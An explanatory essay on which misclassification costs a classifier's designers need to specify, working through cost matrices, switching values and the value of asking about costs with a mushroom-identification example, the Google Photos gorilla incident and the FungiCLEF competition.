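# Which misclassification costs a classifier's designers need to specify

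## What is a classifier's cost matrix, and why does it seem to need millions of answers?

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. Some classifiers separate spam from legitimate e-mail, and others name the plants and animals in pictures. All of them make mistakes, and some mistakes do far more harm than others. Cost-sensitive classification is the branch of machine learning that takes these differences into account. The designers specify a cost for each kind of error, and the classifier chooses the label with the lowest cost on average, which may not be the label most likely to be right. The designers need to specify only two costs when there are two classes, but they appear to need millions when there are thousands of classes. No one would fill in that many, so it matters which costs can affect the classifier's choices.

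The best-known case of a costly misclassification involved Google Photos, an app Google released in May 2015 that labels the people, places and things in a user's pictures. That June, software developer Jacky Alciné found that the app had put photographs of him and a friend, both Black, in an album titled "Gorillas". According to press reports gathered in the AI Incident Database's *Images of Black People Labeled as Gorillas*, Google said it was "appalled and genuinely sorry" and removed the label. By 2018 journalists had found that Google was also blocking labels for other primates.

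The label was still missing when The New York Times published *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023). The newspaper's reporters searched 44 images with several companies' photo apps. Google Photos found the cats and kangaroos but returned nothing for gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys, although the images included all of them. Apple's app had much the same gap. A Google spokesman said the company had decided that the benefit of such labels "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Google made this judgement about the costs of errors after the harm had occurred, and applied it to a whole group of labels at once.

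Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that judgements of this kind belong in the design of the classifier. He distinguishes perceiving from deciding. A network that only perceives might report a 70 percent probability that a dog is a Norfolk terrier and a 30 percent probability that it is a Norwich terrier, and leave the rest of the system to act on those figures. Accuracy is a good objective for that job. But posting a label on someone's photograph is an action with consequences. Unless the labels are always right, somebody has to supply a loss function, the usual machine learning term for a rule that sets the cost of each error.

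Russell considers it almost certain that Google's algorithm minimised a loss function that "assigned equal cost to any error". If so, mistaking a person for a gorilla counted as no worse than mistaking a Norfolk terrier for a Norwich terrier. Russell is inferring this from common practice; he cites no disclosure by Google and grants that it is unclear exactly how the error arose. Two former Google employees blamed a shortage of photographs of Black people in the training data. The inference is still plausible, because equal costs are the default.

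Russell doubts that Google could have written down the right costs, because thousands of possible labels make for millions of possible confusions, each with a cost that may differ from the rest. He proposes instead that the classifier treat the costs as uncertain and occasionally ask its designers a question, such as whether it is worse to mistake a dog for a cat or a person for an animal. He adds that the classifier might well decline to label an image when the costs are very uncertain. The proposal is a small example of Russell's wider programme for machines that are uncertain about human objectives, set out in *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022).

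Machine learning already has an established subfield, active learning, in which an algorithm picks the examples it expects to learn most from and asks a person to label them. The questions are mostly about what a picture shows and seldom about how bad a mistake would be. *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models* (Herde, Huseljic and colleagues, 2021) compares about 60 active-learning strategies and gives a general objective for all of them, which is to choose the sequence of questions that minimises the cost of misclassification plus the cost of annotation. This objective takes the misclassification costs as given, for example as a finished table, whereas Russell's proposal is about how to obtain that table.

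### The table and the rule

Suppose a classifier has K classes. For an input x, such as a photograph, it produces a posterior probability p(j|x) for each class j. This is how likely j is to be the true class, given the photograph. The K probabilities add up to one.

For a classifier with K classes, the cost matrix is a table with K rows and K columns. The entry in row i and column j, C(i,j), is the cost of predicting class i when the true class is j. The diagonal entries, C(j,j), are the costs of correct predictions and are usually zero. Elkan (2001) points out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that the costs need not be money. They can measure wasted time or the severity of an illness.

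For example, users of a mushroom-identification app photograph mushrooms they find and sometimes eat them. The app's classes include the field mushroom and the horse mushroom, which are both edible, and the death cap, which can kill. The costs below are invented, on a scale where confusing the two edible species has a cost of 1.

| Prediction | Truth: field mushroom | Truth: horse mushroom | Truth: death cap |
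|---|---|---|---|
| Field mushroom | 0 | 1 | 10,000 |
| Horse mushroom | 1 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Death cap | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The table is asymmetric, as it should be. Calling a field mushroom a death cap has a cost of 10 because the user throws away a good meal, but calling a death cap a field mushroom may poison somebody.

The expected cost of a prediction is the average of its row, with each entry weighted by the probability of the corresponding truth:

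expected cost of predicting i on input x = Σⱼ p(j|x) · C(i,j)

The decision rule is to compute this sum for every class i and predict the class with the lowest result. Suppose the app gives a photograph a probability of 0.90 for field mushroom, 0.08 for horse mushroom and 0.02 for death cap. Predicting "field mushroom" has an expected cost of 0.08 × 1 + 0.02 × 10,000, or 200.08. The expected cost is 200.90 for "horse mushroom" and 0.98 × 10, or 9.8, for "death cap". The app should therefore predict "death cap", even though its probability is only 0.02.

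Elkan explains that predicting a class in this framework means acting as if it were the true one. This can be rational even when the class is improbable, though such an answer looks odd as a statement of belief. His example is a bank that declines a large card transaction that is most likely legitimate.

Uniform loss, also called 0-1 loss, is the convention that every error has the same cost, so C(i,j) is 1 when i and j differ and 0 when they agree. The expected cost of predicting i is then 1 − p(i|x), the probability of being wrong, and the rule becomes "predict the most probable class". Under uniform loss the same photograph gives expected costs of 0.10 for field mushroom, 0.92 for horse mushroom and 0.98 for death cap, so the app tells the user that it is a field mushroom. The probabilities are the same in both calculations, and only the costs differ. Russell has this difference in mind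 when he calls accuracy a sound objective for perception but an unsound one for action.

Designers can account for costs during training or afterwards, when the classifier turns its probabilities into a label. One common way to do so during training is to change the proportions of the classes in the training data, for instance by duplicating examples of the class that is worse to miss. Elkan works out the correct proportions for two classes, but argues that the change has little effect on the classifiers that standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods produce. He therefore recommends training on the data as they stand and applying the expected-cost rule to the resulting probabilities. His evidence predates modern neural networks, but keeping costs out of training is useful for any classifier with trustworthy probabilities. If the designers of the mushroom app revise a cost, they can change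 one cell of the table without retraining the network. A system that asks about its costs over months of use more or less depends on being able to do this.

The rule also shows that Russell's proposal depends heavily on the classifier being able to ask about costs. Suppose the designers cannot agree on the cost of calling a death cap a field mushroom, and think it equally likely to be 1,000 or 100,000. Each cost enters the expected-cost formula only once, multiplied by a probability, so averaging over the two possibilities gives the same result as a table with the single figure 50,500. If the classifier has no way to learn more about the cost, the uncertainty doesn't affect which label it chooses, and it does no better than one whose designers filled in their best guesses. Russell makes the same point about decisions in general, and notes that the equivalence no longer holds once the machine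 can obtain more evidence about what people want.

### How many entries there are

With K classes, there are K possible true classes and K − 1 wrong answers for each, which makes K(K − 1) possible errors. Each pair of species counts as two errors because C(field mushroom, death cap) and C(death cap, field mushroom) are different costs.

The formula gives six costs for the three mushrooms, 999,000 for 1,000 classes, and 399,980,000 for 20,000 classes. Both of the larger sizes are realistic. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers have used for years to train and compare image classifiers, has a version with 1,000 classes and an original version with 21,000. Each new class adds more costs than the one before. A designer who extends an app from 1,000 species to 1,001 must specify 2,000 more costs, because the new species could be mistaken for any of the old ones and any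 of the old ones for it.

At ten seconds an answer and eight hours a day, one person would need 347 days to fill in the table for 1,000 classes. A large company could pay for that if the errors were serious enough. For 20,000 classes, the same person would need about 139,000 days, or about 555 years at 250 working days a year. Ten seconds is also optimistic, because few people could decide that quickly how much worse it is to mistake one obscure toadstool for another than to mistake a bolete for a puffball.

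If anything, K(K−1) understates the task, because the cost in a single cell may vary from case to case. In Elkan's example of card fraud, approving a fraudulent transaction costs the bank the amount of that transaction. Similarly, calling a death cap a field mushroom matters more to someone picking mushrooms to eat than to someone photographing them on a walk. Russell's lecture slides, in *The Future of AI*, allow for this variation by writing the loss in supervised learning as a function of the input as well as the two labels. Using one table for all users is therefore a simplification, which the counts that follow adopt.

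Designers have shortcuts for filling in a table without considering every cell. A widely used one, meant for data with some very rare classes, sets the cost of mistaking a rare class for a common one at the ratio of their frequencies. This stops a classifier from ignoring rare classes, but frequency is a poor guide to harm. In a mushroom app, the shortcut would assign a high cost to missing a rare, harmless species and a low cost to missing a common, poisonous one.

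### Different tables, same decisions

Some of the numbers in a cost matrix are redundant, because different matrices can lead to identical decisions on every possible input. If enough of the numbers were redundant, designers could specify fewer of them without looking at any photographs.

One source of it is the choice of unit. Multiplying every entry by the same positive number multiplies every expected cost by that number, so the prediction with the lowest expected cost stays the same. Elkan compares this to changing the unit of account. The designers of the mushroom app can therefore use the cost of any one error as their unit and state the others as multiples of it, as in the table above.

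The other source is the baseline. Elkan observes that adding the same constant to every entry of the matrix changes no decision. A stronger statement is also true: the constant can be different for every true class. Suppose that the designers add an amount a(j) to every entry in the column for truth j. The expected cost of predicting i becomes

Σⱼ p(j|x) · (C(i,j) + a(j)) = Σⱼ p(j|x) · C(i,j) + Σⱼ p(j|x) · a(j)

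The last term does not contain i, so it raises the expected cost of every prediction on that input by the same amount and cannot change their order. In the mushroom app, the designers might add 500 to every entry in the death-cap column because anyone who has handled a death cap has run some risk, whatever the app answers. The three expected costs from the earlier example would each rise by 0.02 × 500 = 10, to 210.08, 210.90 and 19.8, and "death cap" would still have the lowest expected cost by the same margin.

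Designers may therefore measure the errors for each true class against the correct answer for that class and set the whole diagonal to zero. They never have to decide whether correctly naming a death cap is worth more than correctly naming a field mushroom.

A dispute over a well-known data set shows the limits of this freedom. The German credit data, which researchers have long used to test classifiers, describe loan applicants and come with a cost matrix. Refusing a customer who would have repaid costs 1, lending to one who defaults costs 5, and the two correct decisions cost nothing. Elkan calls this matrix erroneous. He argues that a refused loan leaves the bank's cash unchanged whichever kind of customer applied, so both entries in the row for refusal should be equal. To support this, he compares a bank that has one customer for each of the matrix's four entries with a bank whose four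 customers all borrow and repay. In cash, the second bank ends up 8 better off than the first, but the published matrix puts the difference at only 6.

The objection is right as accounting, but it doesn't change which loans to make. The corrected matrix assigns 0 to any refusal, 5 to a default and −1 to a repaid loan. Adding 1 to its column for customers who repay gives the published matrix, so by the argument above the two lead to the same decisions. With either one, lending is the better choice whenever the probability of default is below one in six. The published matrix is therefore sound for choosing labels, and goes wrong only in comparisons between groups with different numbers of good customers. Anyone who wants to report the total cost of a year's errors, or to compare one year with another, needs costs measured from a common baseline.

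These equivalences remove K + 1 numbers from the table: one for each of the K classes, because each column can be shifted freely, and one for the choice of unit. With two classes, this removes three of the four entries and leaves only the ratio between the costs of the two errors. This agrees with Elkan's result that a two-class cost matrix has essentially one degree of freedom for decisions, because they depend on a single probability threshold. With many classes, K + 1 is a negligible share of the K² entries.

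| Classes | Entries in the table | Left after setting the diagonal to zero | Left after choosing a unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 999,000 | 998,999 |
| 20,000 | 400,000,000 | 399,980,000 | 399,979,999 |

Counting only the K(K−1) errors already removes most of the redundancy, because it sets the cost of every correct answer to zero. For 1,000 classes, this leaves 999,000 costs, and choosing a unit fixes only one of them.

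Designers can ignore the exact figures in a whole row of the cost matrix in one special case, which Elkan credits to Dragos Margineantu. If predicting one class costs at least as much as predicting another, whatever the true class is, the classifier never needs to predict the first class. This cannot happen as long as errors cost more than correct answers, because each label then has the lowest cost on photographs that certainly show its class, as "field mushroom" does on a photograph of a field mushroom. Google's removal of the gorilla label had the same effect on decisions as giving that label a prohibitive cost, even on photographs of gorillas. In a system with 1,000 classes, removing a label this way spares the designers 999 questions about the cost of applying it wrongly, but users no longer get the label on photographs where it would have been right.

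## When can a single cost change what the classifier does?

A change of unit or baseline must leave the label the same on every possible photograph, so such changes remove few numbers from the table. A real classifier has to label only the photographs its users take. On any one of these, most of the costs in the table apply to true classes whose probability is close to zero, and many of the others belong to labels that are far from the best choice. The designers could change all of those costs a great deal without changing the label.

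### The margin condition

For a single photograph x, the cost C(i,j) appears in only one of the K expected costs, the one for predicting i, where it is multiplied by the posterior probability p(j|x). If the designers change C(i,j) by D, the expected cost of predicting i changes by D × p(j|x), and the other expected costs stay the same.

Whether this changes the label depends on the margin, which is the difference in expected cost between the best prediction and a rival. If i is the best prediction, its expected cost has to rise by more than its margin over the runner-up. If i is a rival, its expected cost has to fall by more than the margin between it and the best prediction. In both cases the label changes only if

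|D| × p(j|x) > margin

and the change is in the right direction. Raising the cost of a prediction that was already losing has no effect, and neither does lowering the cost of the one that was winning.

Dividing the margin by the probability gives the exact value at which the label changes, or the switching value:

switching value of C(i,j) = C(i,j) + (lowest expected cost among the other predictions − expected cost of i) / p(j|x)

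The classifier predicts i when C(i,j) is below this switching value and something else when it is above. If the switching value is negative, the classifier cannot predict i for this photograph, whatever value the designers assign to C(i,j), because costs are never negative.

The app labeled the photograph from the previous section "death cap", which had an expected cost of 9.8, compared with 200.08 for "field mushroom" and 200.90 for "horse mushroom". The table shows how much each of the six error costs would have to change, on its own, to produce a different label.

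| Prediction and truth | Current cost | Probability of that truth | The label changes if the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field mushroom, truth death cap | 10,000 | 0.02 | falls below 486 |
| Horse mushroom, truth death cap | 10,000 | 0.02 | falls below 445 |
| Death cap, truth field mushroom | 10 | 0.90 | rises above 221 |
| Death cap, truth horse mushroom | 10 | 0.08 | rises above 2,388 |
| Field mushroom, truth horse mushroom | 1 | 0.08 | never |
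| Horse mushroom, truth field mushroom | 1 | 0.90 | never |

A cost can therefore change the label only if class j has a non-negligible probability on that photograph and prediction i is in contention there. The last two rows meet only the first condition. The field mushroom and the horse mushroom have 98 percent of the probability between them, but the cost of confusing them is irrelevant because the risk of a death cap rules out both labels. The top row meets both conditions, but the label is the same whether designers set the cost of poisoning somebody at 1,000 or 1,000,000.

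Error costs don't affect the decision when the classifier is certain of the true class. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) illustrates this with the decision whether to quarantine a traveller. If a perfectly accurate test is negative, nobody would quarantine the traveller, however they weigh public health against individual freedom. But people who weigh the two differently may decide differently if the traveller has some symptoms and no test result. Laidlaw and Russell prove that for yes-or-no decisions where the right answer is always certain, every cost matrix that makes mistakes worse than correct decisions leads to the same choices.

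### Which side of the threshold

The arithmetic is simplest with two classes. Suppose the app only has to tell field mushrooms from death caps. Discarding a good mushroom costs 1, and calling a death cap edible costs c. If p is the probability of a death cap, the expected cost of saying "field mushroom" is p × c and the expected cost of saying "death cap" is 1 − p. The app should say "field mushroom" only if

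c < (1 − p) / p

| Probability of a death cap | Say "field mushroom" only if c is below |
|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1.5 |
| 0.02 | 49 |
| 0.001 | 999 |

Textbooks usually solve the same inequality for the probability, which gives the threshold 1/(1 + c) above which the app should say "death cap". *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) writes this threshold as the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the two error costs, and credits the reasoning to Elkan. That form is convenient for running a classifier whose costs are known, but the form in the table is more useful to designers who don't know c, because they can answer a yes-or-no question instead of choosing a number. For the photograph with a 2 percent risk, they only need to say whether poisoning a user is more than 49 times as bad as wasting a mushroom. Most people could answer that immediately, even though they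 might disagree about whether the right figure was 5,000 or 50,000.

The organisers of FungiCLEF, an annual competition in identifying fungi from photographs, set the cost of mistaking a poisonous species for an edible one at 100 and the cost of the opposite mistake at 1 (Picek, Šulc and Matas, *Overview of FungiCLEF 2024*). The paper gives no derivation for the 100, but the three photographs in the table hardly require one, because any cost between 49 and 999 leads the app to reject the two riskier mushrooms and accept the third. Doubling the cost to 200 would lower the probability threshold from 0.99 percent to 0.50 percent, which would change the label only for photographs with a risk of poison between those two values.

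Doctors use the same reasoning to decide when a test result justifies treatment. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) describes a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer. This doctor has a threshold of 10 percent, and so regards a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Other doctors and patients have other thresholds, so the guide compares strategies over the range that a reasonable person might hold, which for this decision stops at 20 percent. In its hypothetical example, using a prediction model to choose whom to biopsy does more good than biopsying everyone unless the threshold is below 2 or 3 percent. A doctor who considers a missed cancer between 4 and 30 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy can therefore adopt the model without specifying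 the ratio more precisely.

The threshold depends on one ratio of costs when there are two classes, but when there are more, it also depends on the costs of the other predictions. For example, the figure of 486 in the first table would be higher if discarding a good field mushroom cost 20 instead of 10. Whether one cost matters can therefore depend on what the designers believe about the others, and a definition has to allow for this.

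### What makes a pair confusable

Suppose the designers have, for each cost, a current estimate and a range of plausible values. An ordered pair (i,j) is confusable if some plausible value of C(i,j) would change the prediction on at least one input the system will receive, with the other costs held at their current estimates. In the formula above, this means that the switching value for that input lies inside the plausible range for C(i,j).

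To test a pair, the designers need a representative sample of photographs, the classifier's posterior probabilities for each one, and the cost estimates and ranges. They don't need to know the true species. Suppose they think that calling a death cap a field mushroom costs between 1,000 and 100,000. For the photograph with a 2 percent risk, the switching value is 486, which is below the range. If another photograph has a probability of 0.999 for field mushroom and 0.001 for death cap, and discarding a field mushroom still costs 10, the switching value is 9,990. This is inside the range, so the pair is confusable, and the designers need to think harder about the cost of a poisoning even though this photograph looks safer.

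A pair of classes can be confusable because of just one photograph in a million, although the rarity of such photographs affects whether a question about the pair is worth asking.

Under the definition, only one cost changes at a time, so it can miss combinations of changes that would change the label. For the photograph with a 2 percent risk, the label stays "death cap" if the designers only lower the cost of calling a death cap a field mushroom from 10,000 to 1,000, or only raise the cost of discarding a field mushroom from 10 to 30. If they make both changes, the expected cost is 20.08 for "field mushroom" and 27.8 for "death cap", so the label changes to "field mushroom".

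A sensible compromise is to run the test with several plausible versions of the whole cost table, and to ignore any pair for which the width of the cost's range times the probability stays below a small tolerance. If all the other costs could vary freely within their ranges, almost every pair would count as confusable, because some combination of those costs will often bring two labels to an exact tie, which even a cost with a one-in-a-billion probability can break. Such ties do little harm, because if a single cost is wrong by D, the expected cost of the chosen label exceeds that of the best label by at most |D| × p(j|x), which is tiny when the probability is.

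### Rare errors and small probabilities

"Only confusable pairs matter" is a fair summary, but it does not mean that only classes that look alike matter. Designers who read it that way would keep the costs of confusing one small brown mushroom with another and ignore any confusion that hardly ever happens.

Designers cannot rule out a pair just because its probability is small, since the rare error could be very costly. They also need a ceiling on its cost. If the probability of a death cap is one in a million, the two-class threshold for c is 999,999. With a discarded mushroom worth a dollar, that is about a million dollars, and many people would put the cost of a death higher. If the designers are sure that c is at most 1,000, they can ignore the risk on any photograph where it is below 1 in 1,001. Without a ceiling, they cannot ignore any probability above zero. The calculation also assumes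 that the classifier can tell a risk of one in a million from one in ten thousand.

In the FungiCLEF competition, a small share of a classifier's errors can account for most of its cost. Chiu, Heil and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Grained Classification for Poisonous Fungi Identification with Transfer Learning*, trained similar classifiers on different portions of the competition's data. One identified 74.9 percent of the test photographs correctly, and its confusions between poisonous and edible species cost an average of 0.414 per photograph. Another identified only 73.0 percent correctly, but its average cost from these confusions was 0.287. Labelling a poisonous mushroom edible costs 100, so the first classifier did this on at most 0.41 percent of the photographs, while it named the wrong species on 25.1 percent. Confusions between poisonous and edible species still made up 62 percent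 of its score on the competition's main measure, which also adds a cost of 1 for every wrong species.

The competition's winners, Wolf, Thelen and Beyerer, designed their system to reduce these rare errors. In *Poison-Aware Open-Set Fungi Classification*, they added a rule that replaces the most probable species with the most probable poisonous one when the latter's confidence score is high enough. Setting the cut-off at a tenth of the top score reduced the cost of poisonous-edible confusions on the validation photographs from 0.181 to 0.076, while the share of photographs assigned the wrong species rose only from 41.0 to 41.6 percent. A cost ratio of 100 suggests a lower cut-off, around a hundredth of the top score, but Wolf and colleagues found that a twentieth already did slightly worse than a tenth. One likely reason is that the network's confidence scores are not accurate probabilities.

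The loose reading also fails when many small probabilities add up. Suppose the app gives a photograph a probability of 0.90 for field mushroom and 0.0001 for each of 1,000 poisonous species. Each poisonous species is very unlikely, but together their probability is 0.1. Suppose the app can also answer "poisonous" without naming a species. The rule of lowest expected cost allows this because, as *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) points out, the available decisions need not match the classes. With FungiCLEF's costs, the expected cost of answering "field mushroom" is 1,000 × 0.0001 × 100, or 10, and the expected cost of answering "poisonous" is 0.90 × 1, or 0.90, so the app should answer "poisonous".

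The costs here matter as a group, which testing them one at a time would not show. Setting the cost for one poisonous species to zero lowers the expected cost of "field mushroom" from 10 to 9.99, far too little to change the answer. But if all 1,000 costs were 5 instead of 100, the expected cost would be 0.50 and the app should say "field mushroom". The threshold is a cost of 9 for every species in the group, the same as for a single species with a probability of 0.10.

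The group matters more if its costs are likely to be wrong in the same direction. Suppose each of the 1,000 costs is equally likely to be 50 or 150. If the designers are unsure how bad poisonings are in general, the costs are all 50 or all 150, and the expected cost of "field mushroom" is either 5 or 15. If the doubts about each species are independent, the errors mostly cancel out, and the expected cost typically stays within about 0.16 of 10. The designers should therefore test costs that share a source of doubt by changing them all together. In FungiCLEF's cost function these costs already change together, because it uses a single cost for mistaking any poisonous species for an edible one.

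Methods that compare classes in pairs tend to miss such blocks. *Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models* (Quintana, Schmid and colleagues, 2025) describes two common ways medical researchers handle more than two outcomes, which are to compare each outcome with each of the others or with all the rest combined. Comparing the field mushroom with each poisonous species in turn would give odds of 9,000 to 1 in its favour every time, while comparing it with all the rest combined would give odds of only 9 to 1. The override rule used by Wolf and colleagues has the same weakness as pairwise comparison, because it uses only the most probable poisonous species. It would leave the answer for this photograph at "field mushroom".

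Small classes make up a large part of the problem for real mushroom apps. According to *Improving Fungi Prototype Representations for Few-Shot Classification* (2025), rare or poorly recorded species account for about 20 percent of confirmed observations, or some 20,000 records. If a classifier includes these species and its probabilities match how often they occur, it will assign them about a fifth of its total probability over all photographs, but seldom much to any one species.

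### Why confusion counts are the wrong test

A confusion matrix, the table of how often a classifier predicts i when the truth is j, can mislead designers about which costs matter. Most teams already have one, usually from a test in which the classifier picked the most probable class. They may assume that the cells with many errors need a cost and that the empty cells are safe to skip.

Suppose 1,000 users each send in a photograph to which the app assigns a probability of 0.98 for field mushroom and 0.02 for death cap, and these probabilities are accurate. The app labels all 1,000 photographs "field mushroom" under uniform loss and "death cap" when c is 100. The expected counts are as follows.

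| Prediction | Uniform loss: truth field mushroom | Uniform loss: truth death cap | c = 100: truth field mushroom | c = 100: truth death cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field mushroom | 980 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Death cap | 0 | 0 | 980 | 20 |

The cost of a false alarm, where the app labels a field mushroom "death cap", is one of the two costs that decide the label. A designer working from the matrix for uniform loss would conclude that this cost can be left out, because the false-alarm cell is empty. If a false alarm costs 1, the threshold for c, the cost of a poisoning, is 49, and an app with c at 100 should choose "death cap". If a false alarm costs 3, the threshold is 147, and the same app should choose "field mushroom". With c at 100 and a false alarm at 1, the false-alarm cell becomes the fullest in the table, with 980 discarded mushrooms. That policy is still better, at a total cost of 980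 against 2,000 for the 20 poisonings under uniform loss.

The override rule in the FungiCLEF system had a milder version of this effect. Wolf and colleagues attribute the small rise in species errors to edible mushrooms that the classifier had labelled correctly before the change but then labelled poisonous. A count made without the rule would not include those errors. Elkan describes an extreme case. When all classes but one are rare, C4.5, a standard algorithm for building decision trees, often simplifies its tree until it assigns every example to the common class. The confusion matrix rows for all other classes are then empty, even for classes that would be very costly to miss.

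A cell with many errors can also mislead. Suppose another 1,000 photographs each have a probability of 0.70 for field mushroom and 0.30 for horse mushroom. Under uniform loss, the app labels them all "field mushroom" and is wrong about 300 times. If labelling a field mushroom "horse mushroom" costs 1, the opposite mistake would have to cost more than 2.33 before the app should switch to "horse mushroom". Both species are edible, so the designers may be confident that this cost is between 0.5 and 2. If so, no plausible cost would change the label, and the pair isn't confusable on these photographs, even though it produces 15 times as many errors as the death caps did.

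Confusion-matrix counts are misleading because they depend on the decision rule as well as on the classifier. A matrix measured under uniform loss describes a rule that the designers are about to replace. It also leaves out the probabilities they need. A photograph with a 40 percent risk of showing a death cap and one with a 0.1 percent risk are both counted as "field mushroom", although the label changes when c passes 1.5 for the first and 999 for the second. The posterior probabilities preserve this difference, so a team that saves them for a representative sample of photographs can recalculate every switching value after each revision of the costs, without running the classifier again.

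## When is it worth asking about a cost rather than acting or abstaining?

Learning the misclassification cost for a confusable pair of classes could change a label, but the answer may not be worth the designers' time. Without it, the classifier can still choose a label or abstain. To decide whether to ask, the designers need to know how much the answer would save.

Ronald Howard proposed a way to measure what information is worth in *Information Value Theory* (1966). His example is a construction company that must bid for a contract without knowing what its competitors will bid. The most the company should pay a clairvoyant to reveal the lowest competing bid is its expected profit if it learns that figure before bidding, minus its expected profit if it doesn't. This difference is the value of information. For a classifier, it is the expected fall in cost from learning an answer before choosing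 a label.

To write this for an unknown cost, let L(x, C) be the lowest expected cost available on photograph x when the cost matrix is C:

L(x, C) = minᵢ Σⱼ p(j|x) · C(i,j)

value of the answer on x = L(x, mean of C) − mean of L(x, C)

The first term is the lowest expected cost under the designers' current beliefs. To calculate the second, the designers find the lowest expected cost given each possible answer, then average these costs, weighted by the answers' probabilities. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the same formula to AI assistants that can ask users what they want. Their assistant asks a question only if its value exceeds the burden of asking it.

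The value can never be negative. Whatever the answer, the classifier could still give the label it would have given without asking. If it always did so, its average cost would equal the first term, and choosing the best label for each answer cannot increase it. Philosophers usually credit this result to I. J. Good's work of the 1960s, although Janina Hosiasson proved it in 1931. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for it: the same options must be open after the question as before, and the question must change only what the system knows.

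The first term uses the mean of C because a system that cannot ask can replace each unknown cost with its mean without losing anything. As Russell points out, this stops being valid once the system can learn more. If it treats the mean as the true cost, the two terms are equal, so every question has a value of zero and the system never asks. To decide whether to ask, it needs the possible costs and their probabilities. Once it has decided not to ask, the mean is enough to choose the label.

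### Where an answer is worth most

The app that only has to tell field mushrooms from death caps has a cost of 1 for a false alarm and c for missing a death cap. Its designers haven't settled whether it is for walkers, who only want to know what they are looking at, or for foragers, who will eat what they pick. For walkers, calling a death cap a field mushroom is no worse than a false alarm, so c is 1. For foragers, c is 100. The designers think the two audiences are equally likely, so the mean of c is 50.5.

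| Probability of a death cap | Best label without asking, and its expected cost | Lowest cost if c = 1 | Lowest cost if c = 100 | Average with the answer | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Death cap, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.40 | Death cap, 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.02 | Death cap, 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 0.001 | Field mushroom, 0.0505 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.0505 | 0 |

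At a risk of 2 percent, the threshold for c is 49. The mean is slightly above that, so without an answer the app labels the mushroom "death cap", at an expected cost of 0.98. If the answer is 1, which has an even chance, the app switches to "field mushroom" and the expected cost drops to 0.02. The expected saving from an answer is therefore half of 0.96, or 0.48.

At a risk of 40 percent, the same switch saves only 0.20, because "field mushroom" is then a poor label even for walkers. The answer is worth half of that, or 0.10. At a risk of 0.1 percent, the app gives the label "field mushroom" whoever its users are, so the answer is worth nothing.

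The answer has some value whenever the threshold lies between the two plausible costs, at risks between about 1 and 50 percent. Its value is highest, at just over 0.48, when the risk is 1.94 percent and the threshold equals the mean cost. It falls to zero at 50 percent, where the classifier's uncertainty about the species is greatest. A system that asked about costs whenever its confidence was low would therefore start with the photographs for which the answer matters least. Low confidence is a reason to get a second photograph or have an expert look at the mushroom, but it gives the designers little reason to think harder about poisonings.

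Measuring how much an answer reduces uncertainty doesn't solve this. The designers start with two equally likely values for c, so the answer always provides exactly one bit of information, whether in the first row of the table or the third.

Tests on AI assistants support basing the decision to ask on value rather than confidence, although the uncertainty in these tests was about what a user wanted, not about the costs of errors. Dong and colleagues compared their rule with simpler ones, such as asking a fixed number of questions or asking until the assistant is confident enough. The tasks included guessing an animal, diagnosing an illness and recommending a flight. Their rule matched or beat the best-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. In a game where a correct diagnosis earned ten times as many points as a correctly guessed animal, and each question deducted 0.05 points, their rule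 scored 5.01 with one model, compared with 3.65 for the best alternative.

With a penalty of 0.20 per question, however, the assistant scored −0.96, while one that never asked scored 0. If its probabilities are accurate, an assistant that asks only when the expected gain exceeds the penalty should do no worse on average than one that never asks. The probabilities came from a language model and were less reliable for illnesses than for animals, so the assistant probably overestimated the value of the answers.

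Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested their own version on ambiguous questions, with a language model simulating the user. With one of the models they tried, methods designed to reduce uncertainty about the user's meaning gave answers of similar quality but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as their version did.

The calculation so far assumes that the designers' answer is certain to be right. The notes for *ECE 307*, a University of Illinois course on engineering decisions, give the general result that a perfect answer is worth at least as much as an imperfect one. If the designers' answer is right 80 percent of the time, its value at a 2 percent risk falls from 0.48 to 0.28. At a 40 percent risk, even an answer that is right 99 percent of the time is worth nothing. After the answer "1", there would still be a 1 percent chance that c is 100, so the mean of c would be 1.99. That is above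 the threshold of 1.5, so the app would say "death cap" whatever the answer.

### What the question costs

*UCP-Networks* (2013), on learning people's preferences by asking them, weighs the burden on the person answering against the benefit of a better decision. Ha and Haddawy (2013), in *Problem-Focused Incremental Elicitation of Multi-Attribute Utility Models*, consider long questioning a particular drawback when little is at stake or time is short. Both are often true when the app identifies a single mushroom, so few questions would be worth asking if it had to consult its designers about every photograph.

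But an answer about an error cost can be reused. Once the mushroom app has learned c, it can use the figure on every photograph, whereas an assistant that asks which flight a traveller prefers can use the answer only for that booking or a few later ones. The app labels each photograph separately, so the total value of knowing c is the sum of its values for the individual photographs. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) describes this effect for separate decisions whose utilities add together.

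Suppose that in one year the app receives 5,000 photographs with a 40 percent risk and 2,000 with a 2 percent risk, and that all the others have a risk below 0.9 percent. If a false alarm costs a dollar, the answer is worth 5,000 × $0.10 = $500 on the first group, 2,000 × $0.48 = $960 on the second, and nothing on the rest, for a total of $1,460 a year. Asking is worthwhile if finding the answer would take $1,000 of the designers' time, but not if it would take $5,000, unless they expect to use the answer for several years.

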